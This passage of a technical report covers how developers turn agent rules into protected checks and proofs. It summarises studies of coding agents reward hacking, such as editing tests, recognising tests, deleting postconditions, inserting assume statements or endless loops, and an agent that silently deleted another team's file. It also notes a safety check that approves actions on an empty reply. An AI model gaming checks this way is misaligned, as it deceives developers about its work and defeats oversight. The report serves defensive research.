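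Unlike a sentence in a rules file, however, tests can be run by the agent. They also show names and conventions that the next request's hidden tests depend on, so part of the gain may have come from better guesses about the new feature. FeatureArc's agents had the earlier written specifications in their conversation and still broke working features, but there was no comparison group without those specifications. BOBA-Bench would allow a more direct experiment. Each of its conversations contains only the current specification, so researchers could add the earlier ones that still apply, keep their tests hidden, and count how many previously passing tests fail.

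## Turning written rules into checks, and protecting the checks

A test is one kind of executable check, and a developer can write checks for many other rules too. The agent then works in a check-and-repair loop:

1. A developer or a language model translates the written rule into a program that decides whether an edit kept it.
2. The agent edits the code.
3. The check runs on the result.
4. If the check finds a violation, the agent gets a message naming the rule and the place in the code, and edits again.
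5. The loop ends when the check passes or the agent has used up a fixed number of rounds.

For the faulty 1% fee, the message might be "balances total 699 instead of 700 after transfer(A, B, 100)". This is more useful than the notice in BOBA-Bench, which helped even though it reported only that there was a failure. The loop works only for rules a program can check, and Voria and colleagues obtained accepted scripts for just 4,123 of their 14,902 candidate instructions. It also gives the agent a check to pass, and an agent can sometimes pass it without following the rule.

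### Three levels of assurance

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, distinguish three levels at which a program can hold a language model to a rule. Applied to a coding agent and the ledger, they look like this:

| Level | "Do not edit the tests" | "The balances add up to 700" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | A line in AGENTS.md | A line in AGENTS.md |
| Code-checked | A script compares the test files before and after the edit | An assertion adds up the balances after each call |
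| Capability-bound | The agent has no permission to write to the test folder | New code can change balances only through a fixed operation, `move` |

A prompt-only rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or other text leads it to ignore the rule. A code-checked rule fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound rule can't fail as long as the boundary holds. In the ledger, `move` would subtract an amount from one account and add the same amount to another. A transfer with a fee would then take two calls, `move(A, B, 100)` and `move(A, Fees, 1)`, and no series of such calls could change the total. The developer would also have to stop the agent from editing `move`.

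Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent programs, including Codex and Gemini CLI, where the program calls a model and acts on its reply. Their figures therefore describe how agent makers constrain models, not how developers constrain coding agents. For 67% of the rules that applied to the request itself, the program only asked the model to comply. They also found 268 rules about the form of a reply, such as a maximum list length, that appeared only in a prompt although code could have checked them.

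At 82% of the call sites in these programs, code ran a check both before and after the call. To find out whether the checks were sufficient, Weng and colleagues had one agent work out, without seeing the code, which rules each call needed. Other agents extracted the rules that the code enforced and compared the two lists, and human reviewers checked the results. Only 5.3% of the call sites met every rule on their list, and only 25% of the rules that needed a capability boundary had one. In Skyvern, a program that operates web browsers, the policy check correctly denied an action, but the code that carries out actions never read the denial.

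The 5.3% figure overstates the security risk. Weng and colleagues screened the 1,697 gaps for security consequences and ruled out 83% of them. For each of the 38 weaknesses they triggered, a patch that enforced the missing rule in code stopped the original exploit, but it blocked every variant in only 23 cases.

### ContextCov

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automates the translation from rules to checks for a whole AGENTS.md file. The tool first splits the file along its headings and keeps the headings above each rule, because they often limit its scope. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies to backend tests, not to the whole project. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense by itself, then sorts it into one of four kinds:

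| Kind of rule | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Never use `npm run compile` | A wrapper intercepts the command and refuses to run it |
| Source code | Use arrow functions instead of anonymous function expressions | A search through the parsed code |
| Architecture, decidable by program | Files in `workbench/` belong in one of four subfolders | A search through file paths and the graph of imports |
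| Architecture, needs judgement | Do not use another component's storage keys | A language model reads the change and can only give a warning |

For the first three kinds, Claude Code writes a small Python program, tries it on the repository and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. The finished checks go into a file that developers can read, edit or switch off. None of these checks tests how the software behaves when it runs, so the ledger's total would need an assertion or a property-based test instead, though the loop would work the same way.

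Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. Because the issues are older than rules files, a language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each project from its contributor guides and test and style settings. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks.

GPT-5.2 then attempted every task under three conditions, always with the AGENTS.md file. In the first it had nothing else, in the second another model (Claude Opus 4.5) criticised its patches, and in the third ContextCov's checks ran on its work. It could receive up to five rounds of feedback from the critic or the checks.

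| | Rules file alone | Model critic | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time spent producing feedback | None | 134 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Average total time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

With ContextCov, the agent resolved 22 issues that it had failed with the rules file alone, and failed 9 that it had resolved with the rules file alone. Sharma reports that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), as is the difference between ContextCov and the critic (p = 0.046). But Sharma made three comparisons without correcting for this, and neither result would be significant after a standard correction. The experiment is good evidence that the checks did no overall harm to the agent's work, though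 only weak evidence that they improved it.

Tasks took about 29% longer with the checks than with the rules file alone. The checks used far fewer resources than the critic, which read about three times as much text. These figures cover only the feedback, not the work of generating the 788 checks.

### Who judged compliance

The checks that gave the agent feedback also measured its compliance. In the other two conditions, the agent never saw the checks' messages. The 88.3% therefore mainly shows that an agent usually fixes a violation when a program points it out. If a check covers only half of a rule, an agent that follows that half counts as fully compliant.

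Sharma also had the model critic rate the final patches from all three conditions, which is a more independent measure for two of them. The critic found no fault with 30.1% of the ContextCov patches and 29.2% of those made with the rules file alone. Sharma concludes that the critic flags things the checks don't cover. Another possibility is that ContextCov improved little beyond what its own checks measure. Human reviewers who didn't know which condition a patch came from could settle this.

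The critic condition did best on the critic's rating, with 50.3% of patches free of complaints. This may be the same effect, but the figures are suspicious because Sharma reports identical results from the executable checks and the critic for this condition: 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree so exactly, so Sharma may have copied one set of figures from the other. Until someone clarifies this, the result that a model critic makes compliance worse than a rules file alone shouldn't carry much weight.

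### Passing a check without keeping the rule

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to measure because a patch that passes by cheating gets the same result as one that does the task as intended. Efroni addresses this by planting shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

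*ImpossibleBench*, a submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, instead makes it impossible to pass honestly. It changes the tests for programming puzzles and repository tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For the ledger, the description might say that a transfer of 100 leaves A with 400, while the altered test expects 401. Another variant keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so that A would have to hold both 400 and 401. Any pass then means that the agent violated the description. For the repository tasks, the researchers verified that both the known correct repair and an empty edit fail the altered tests.

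The agents could read and change the tests, but their instructions forbade changing them. Some changed the tests anyway. Others left them unchanged but wrote code that recognised the tests or interfered with the comparison, instead of doing what the description required.

With loose instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests. The rate fell to 1% with strict instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code to pass it. With the same strict instructions, o3, another OpenAI model, cheated on 33%. On repository tasks, which are closer to a coding agent's usual work, GPT-5 cheated in 66% of cases with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one. A developer who tried the strict prompt only on small problems would have greatly overestimated its effect.

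Repeated attempts also increased cheating. When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, their average success on the ordinary repository tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. This matters for the check-and-repair loop, which relies on repeated attempts. Even without cheating, each round gives a faulty edit another chance to pass. By the same formula as for random test inputs, a check that wrongly accepts 5% of faulty edits has a 23% chance of accepting at least one of five independent ones. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent uses the feedback, which can lead it to a correct edit sooner or to a faulty edit that passes.

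### Current rates

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 newer models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker's newest reports include those on the two GPT-6.2 models, Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other rates below.

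| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also don't measure how much models have improved since *ImpossibleBench*, because an agent can complete Gray Swan's tasks honestly.

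Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a test. Faisal describes one of its scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, which in this report's terms is a silent violation of a frame condition.

Strict prompts still help with newer models, but unevenly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but raised it for four models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also measured cheating on cybersecurity tasks and treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitoring model may miss some cases.

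Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. If several agents work on the same repository, it therefore seems sensible to keep rejected patches out of the record that the others read.

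### Keeping the check outside the agent's reach

If the agent can edit the check, a pass is almost worthless as evidence about the code, because the agent can always write a check that accepts the ledger, however broken the ledger is. A pass is useful evidence only if the check depends on something the agent can't change.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, build their design on this argument. It has a worker (here, the agent), a gate (the check) and a budget that limits the number of attempts. Before the run, the developer lists the files that the worker may not write, including the gate's code, its reference data and the settings that determine which tests run. The gate is independent if it meets three conditions:

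- The gate and the worker are separate objects.
- The gate doesn't read the worker's account of its own work.
- The gate's code is among the protected files.

Many teams keep a validation step in the same repository as the work. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, this meets only the first condition, because one commit can change both the ledger and the test that checks it. If the validator is a language model that also reads the agent's summary, a persuasive summary may influence its verdict.

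After each attempt, Bhardwaj and colleagues' procedure checks the protected files for changes and ends the run if it finds any. Otherwise it runs the gate and records the verdict. A task can be marked "done" only after a recorded pass. They prove that every run marked "done" has a passing verdict on record for each step. This holds because no branch of the procedure depends on the worker's claim to have finished. In the Codex loop, by contrast, the model's final message ends the turn.

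The proof guarantees only that a verdict exists, so the verdict may still be wrong. The agent and the check can also be independent in this sense and still make related mistakes, especially if the same model wrote both the code and the check.

In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only prevented agents from changing them and preserved the agents' success on ordinary tasks. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mainly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop cheating through the code itself. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

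An invariant can avoid this trade-off. If a test uses one fixed transfer, the agent can write the expected answer into the code. The rule "the total stays the same for every transfer" gives it no specific answer to copy, so the developer can show the rule to the agent and let a property-based testing tool generate new transfers for each run. Code that passes thousands of these tests probably does preserve the total, provided that the agent cannot change the tool or the check.

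### Checks that accept too much

A check that the worker can't alter can still pass for the wrong reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe one of their own checks, for a task to repair a set of accounts, that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty set of accounts satisfies both conditions, so a worker could have passed by deleting everything. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but the check didn't test for it. "No balance is negative" has the same weakness, because it is true of a ledger with no accounts. The repaired check lists the original transactions and requires all of them to remain. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this kind of defect in their catalogue, all of which had passed review.

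They also found checks that rely on a value supplied by the code under test. Suppose the check for the ledger calls the ledger's own `total()` function, and an agent changes it to return a stored number but forgets to update that number. The check still gets 700 even when the real balances no longer add up to 700. Reading the balances directly and adding them up outside the agent's code avoids this.

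Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much their checks missed by running them on mutants, which are deliberately damaged copies of correct results. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 mutants, but the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find the defects in the checks. When they introduced new kinds of damage and left the checks unchanged, the checks accepted 23.3% of the mutants. ContextCov's compliance rate has a similar weakness, because the same checks guided the work and measured the result.

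A developer can run a smaller version of this test before relying on a new check for an invariant. The check should accept the current program and reject a deliberately broken copy, such as the ledger with the uncredited fee.

When code can check only part of a rule, a language model can judge the rest, but the developer should require every edit to pass both checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an edit then has to pass the code check whatever the model decides. A model that is too strict can still reject good work.

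### When the rule has to change

Protected checks conflict with the request when the request itself changes the contract. With the flat fee, for example, the old test that expects A to hold 400 should fail. An agent that must pass all the tests and may not edit them is then in the same position as the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, though nobody intended it. It can ignore the request, cheat, or stop and ask, so the loop needs to let it ask.

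*ImpossibleBench* tried this by letting agents flag a task for a person and end the run. On the repository tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of success on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Bhardwaj and colleagues' procedure similarly pauses a run that needs a person's approval until the person decides.

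In a good request, the agent names the clause that has to change, the replacement it proposes and the reason. For the fee, it could write, "This test expects A = 400, but the fee makes it 395. Could you update the test?" If the developer agrees, they change the protected test and the agent continues with the new version. The developer can avoid the interruption by updating the contract before handing over the task, and both invariants stay protected either way.

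Sharma suggests that an agent could propose a correction to the rules file when it runs into a badly worded rule. A person would have to approve each correction, because otherwise the agent could remove any rule that was in its way. The same concern applies to formal specifications, which an agent could weaken until a proof succeeds.

### The cost of false alarms

ContextCov reported 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. Human annotators examined 384 of them and confirmed 82.8%, so about one alarm in six was false, partly because the tool interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm", a rule about which tool to use for installing packages, as a ban on three similar tools throughout the project. Sharma accepts this strictness because a developer can correct a false alarm by clarifying the rule or adding an exception, whereas a missed violation may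 stay in the code.

A false alarm can do more than waste a round, though, because an agent that acts on it may damage correct code. In BOBA-Bench, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions did little harm, but the rejection messages didn't include what to change.

False alarms also add up over many checks. ContextCov generated an average of 66 checks per project. If each one wrongly rejected 1% of correct edits, independently of the others, about 48% of correct edits would trigger at least one false alarm. In the experiment, pylint had the most checks, 135. The agent resolved three of pylint's six issues with the rules file alone and none with ContextCov. Six issues are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is worth watching for. ContextCov can apply the checks only to the lines that the agent changed, so the agent at least doesn't have to fix old violations.

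A check can also fail to run, and the loop must not treat this as a pass. Weng and colleagues found that an optional safety check in Gemini CLI uses a model to decide whether an action is allowed, and approves the action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or never arrives. Such failures are not always the agent's fault, so Bhardwaj and colleagues handle them according to which file caused the problem. If the agent was supposed to write the file and it is unreadable, the check rejects the edit and the agent tries again. If the file belongs to the check, the run stops with an error, because nothing the agent is allowed to do could fix it.

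## Proving that an edit keeps the invariant

A run-time check catches a broken invariant only on inputs that somebody tries. A static verifier reads the code and its contract and tries to prove, without running the program, that the contract holds for every permitted input. Such proofs used to take too much work for nearly all software, but language models are reducing that work. However, a model can get a proof accepted by proving very little or by changing what has to be proved.

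### From an edit to a formula

The verifier works with symbols instead of particular balances. For the faulty 1% fee edit, which forgets to credit Fees, a transfer from A to B gives it this problem, where A' is A's balance after the call:

```
assume     A + B + Fees = 700  and  A >= amount + fee
code       A' = A - amount - fee
           B' = B + amount
           Fees' = Fees
prove      A' + B' + Fees' = 700
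```

Substituting the middle lines into the last one gives 700 - fee = 700, which is false unless the fee is 0. The verifier passes the condition to a solver, which looks for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate the conclusion. It finds some, such as A = 500 and amount = 100. Once the agent adds the line that credits Fees, the fee cancels out and no such values exist.

The repaired edit still doesn't satisfy its whole contract, because a customer can send money to the Fees account. After `transfer(A, Fees, 100)`, Fees gains 101, the 100 transferred plus the fee of 1, but the postcondition for b requires a gain of 100. The total is still 700, so a test of the total would pass, as would any test that transfers money only between A and B. The developer has to either forbid such transfers or correct the postcondition.

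Verifiers of this kind check one function at a time. When a function calls another, they rely on the called function's contract and ignore its code. This is useful when an edit changes a contract, because the verifier reports unchanged callers that no longer meet it, such as the function that closes accounts.

### The three duties of a loop invariant

Loops need extra help, because a verifier can't follow a loop through every possible number of passes. Someone has to supply a loop invariant, a property that is true before and after each pass. Take a function that adds up the balances of n accounts:

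```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n
    total = total + balance[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Let sum(i) be the sum of the first i balances. The postcondition is total = sum(n), and a suitable invariant is 0 <= i <= n and total = sum(i). Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, set out the three conditions that an invariant must satisfy:

1. It is true at the start. Both i and total are 0, and so is sum(0). This also requires n to be at least 0, so the function needs that as a precondition.
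2. Each pass preserves it. If total = sum(i) and i < n, the pass adds the next balance, so the new total is sum(i + 1). The new i is at most n.
3. It is strong enough at the end. The loop stops when i < n is false. Since i is also at most n, it must equal n, so total = sum(n).

Other candidates fail at least one of these duties:

| Candidate | True at the start | Preserved by each pass | Strong enough at the end |
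|---|---|---|---|
| total = sum(n) | No | No | Yes |
| 0 <= i <= n | Yes | Yes | No |
| total <= 700 | Yes | No | No |
| 0 <= i <= n and total = sum(i) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third candidate fails even though it is true whenever the function runs on a ledger that totals 700 and has no negative balances. The verifier has to consider every state that satisfies the candidate, including one where total is 600 and the next balance is 500. Preservation was also the hardest of the three requirements for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in Akhond and colleagues' experiment. Its success rate was 45% for the start, 40% for the end and 15% for preservation.

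The three duties establish the right result only if the loop ends. To prove that it ends, the programmer names a quantity that shrinks with every pass and can't go below zero, such as n - i.

### What a proof adds and what it assumes

A test of three thousand random transfers can miss a fault that affects one transfer in a thousand. A proof rules out the fault for every transfer, and it adds no work while the program runs.

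A proof shows that an edit keeps the invariant only under certain assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. If the contract omits the total, the proof doesn't cover it. If unverified code calls `transfer` with too large an amount, the proof doesn't apply to that call. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that proving properties of the compiled program avoids that assumption. Such a proof still requires an accurate model of the processor and the operating system.

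A failed proof doesn't mean the code is wrong, because the verifier may only need a hint. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The invariants were sufficient, but Dafny finished the proof only after someone added an assertion that a slice of an array from beginning to end equals the array's full contents.

Writing the hints and invariants is most of the work. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows a C function that appends an element to a list, with 16 lines of code that need 34 lines of annotations. It also cites the verification of Amazon's authorization engine, which took four person-years of expert work.

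### How far models get

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are well suited to writing such proofs. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured how often this succeeds. "Vericoding" is their word for generating verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, though they ran their experiments only on those that passed quality checks. The model had to write both the function and the proof, usually in at most five attempts, and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. They tested nine models in three languages:

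| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Part of the difference comes from the languages. Dafny's numbers can be arbitrarily large, while a Verus proof also has to show that a calculation never exceeds the range of a machine integer. In Lean, the writer has to construct more of the proof by hand.

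Later scores are much higher. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of a subset of 423 Lean specifications. It worked as an agent with a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library and up to 50 model calls per task. Because this was a subset, the score isn't exactly comparable with the earlier 27%. Yao also found that, without extended reasoning, newer closed American models did about as well as the older ones in the original set-up, so much of the gain seems to come from giving the model more attempts and better tools. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code.

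Bursuc and colleagues' tasks typically need under 100 lines of code. For proofs in larger systems, *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) reports results on 560 tasks from six verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Files in this benchmark average 947 lines, compared with 32 in a benchmark of small algorithms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 54% of the system tasks and 76% of the small ones, with up to 600 outputs per task. The system tasks cost $39 each on average. A much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on 6.9 million synthetic proofs, managed 49% for $0.61 each. (47 of the 560 tasks counted as failures for every model because they were too long for the small one.)

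All these experiments fixed the specification in advance, and none required a model to edit a verified program and then prove the old invariants again.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the method to software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail).

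Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to the library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the test fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope:

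- The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes its input to the code.
- The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

The test programs are also single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover races like the two simultaneous withdrawals described earlier. They don't cover code that the tests never reach either.

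The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. In OpenNET's example, a binary with 18,000 instructions has a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person could review that much text, so whether the result can be trusted depends on the checker and the specification. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

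Most of these guarantees concern crashes, so a library that calculates a wrong balance but exits normally still satisfies them. The exception is the clause about assertions. If a fuzz test for the ledger made arbitrary transfers and asserted after each one that the total was still 700, a proof of the same kind would establish the invariant for every input under the size limit. The project also went beyond crashes at least once, when Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

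### Accepted proofs that establish little

Kleppmann is right that the checker rejects invalid proofs, but a valid proof can be about almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, has Dafny verify it and then translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks. For every program that Dafny accepted, they checked if it had a postcondition (`ensures` in Dafny) and if any postcondition referred to a named definition in the specification:

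| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted, had one tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

If a program has no postcondition, Dafny still proves that it terminates and doesn't, for example, read past the end of an array, but it proves nothing about the result. So it would accept the faulty fee edit if somebody deleted the contract. The method's example prompt encouraged leaving out postconditions, because it showed a function without one and a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

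Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is vacuous. A function that doubles a number might have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is complete but fails their check because it refers to no named definition. A specification that does refer to one passes even if the definition is always true, so the 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs. A more informative figure is the 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs that had no postcondition.

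Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs (99.1%), but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed a stricter set of tests. At least 355 of the accepted programs (22%) therefore failed those tests.

In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that lacks a postcondition tied to a named specification. The resulting Rust programs still failed hidden tests in 124 of 1,080 cases (11.5%) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak specifications may be one cause. For example, if the named specification for a function that should return the largest number in a list requires only a result of at least 0, code that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes verification. The translation into Rust or the hidden tests could also be at fault, and the totals don't show how many failures each caused.

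They also tested the contracts directly on the second benchmark. Of the 1,316 programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) had a contract that also passed its tests, which included checks that it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. So a correct program can have a contract that would let a later, faulty edit through. Similarly, fewer than half of the accepted contracts in VerusEval passed every check.

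Specifications that people provide can be weak too. In a small random sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

### Changing what there is to prove

A model that can't prove a contract may change the program or the contract until the proof works, much as the agents in *ImpossibleBench* changed tests. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a model was supposed only to add loop invariants to a sorting routine, but it also changed `b := a+1` to `b := a`, so the verifier checked a different program.

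Their system prevents this by using Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the model's answer and requiring the remaining code to be identical to the original. With this check, a set of stock hints and a step that removes unprovable invariants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 86% of the proofs in DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs. Bursuc and colleagues had reported 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the same benchmark, and 96% for their models combined. However, Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 programs (9%) didn't compile as supplied, so the combined score of 96% suggests that models altered some programs, perhaps only to repair them.

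The Verus training work found three ways in which models, especially smaller ones, changed the contract or evaded it:

- One model deleted the word `ensures`, so the postconditions below it became preconditions. The function then assumed what it was supposed to prove.
- Another put the postcondition into an `assume` statement, which the verifier accepts without proof.
- A third added an endless loop before the function returned its result. Since the function never returned, every promise about its result counted as proved.

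The researchers' program catches the deleted keyword by computing a fingerprint of each function's specification before and after the model's work. It rejects the answer if any fingerprint differs, a function is missing, or the model has added assumptions. Newer versions of Verus also require a proof that every loop ends. The researchers warn that without such a filter, training makes a model cheat more and more, because the accepted cheats become training examples.

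Neither study gives a rate of cheating for current models, and stronger models may cheat less. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which the team never caught Claude Opus adding assumptions or taking shortcuts. A mistake in the part of the project that the proofs take for granted had weakened a theorem, but Claude still proved the stronger version. This is one team's experience, and the team may have missed some shortcuts.

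### Keeping the contract but failing the proof

In the VeriFast study, models usually left the contract alone and failed to prove it. Fan and colleagues gave 303 C functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to add whatever the verifier VeriFast needed. Each function came in three versions, and each model had one attempt per version, which makes 2,727 answers:

| How the prompt described the behaviour | Contract equivalent or stronger | Function verified |
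|---|---|---|
| In words | 83% | 24.6% |
| As a formal contract | 97% | 29.5% |
| As a formal contract with extra details for the proof | 97% | 39.9% |
| All versions | 92% | 31.4% |

Models weakened the contract in 114 answers when they had received only a description in words, but in only 2 of 1,818 answers when they started from a formal contract. They preserved the code's behaviour in 91% of all answers, and more than half of the rest were compilation errors, which nobody could overlook.

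The low success rate is probably out of date, because the models are old and ran without the verifier's error messages. In a sample of failed answers, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of VeriFast and its rules for reasoning about memory, and a model can correct such errors with feedback. A failed proof also does less harm than a weakened contract, because the developer learns that the invariant is unproved. The 92% figure covers all answers, though, including the two thirds that failed, so it doesn't show how many successful proofs relied on a changed contract.

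Fan and colleagues object to forbidding all changes, because some programs can't be verified until someone strengthens a contract or modifies the code. An edit such as adding the transfer fee requires both. A developer can still use the fingerprint comparison by updating the contract before the edit. The protection has to include every definition the contract uses, since redefining "total" as the constant 700 would change the invariant's meaning without changing its wording.

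Alternatively, the verifier could compare the contracts' meanings. It would accept a new contract that meets Liskov and Wing's two conditions for a safe replacement, and refer any other change, such as the one for the fee, to a person.
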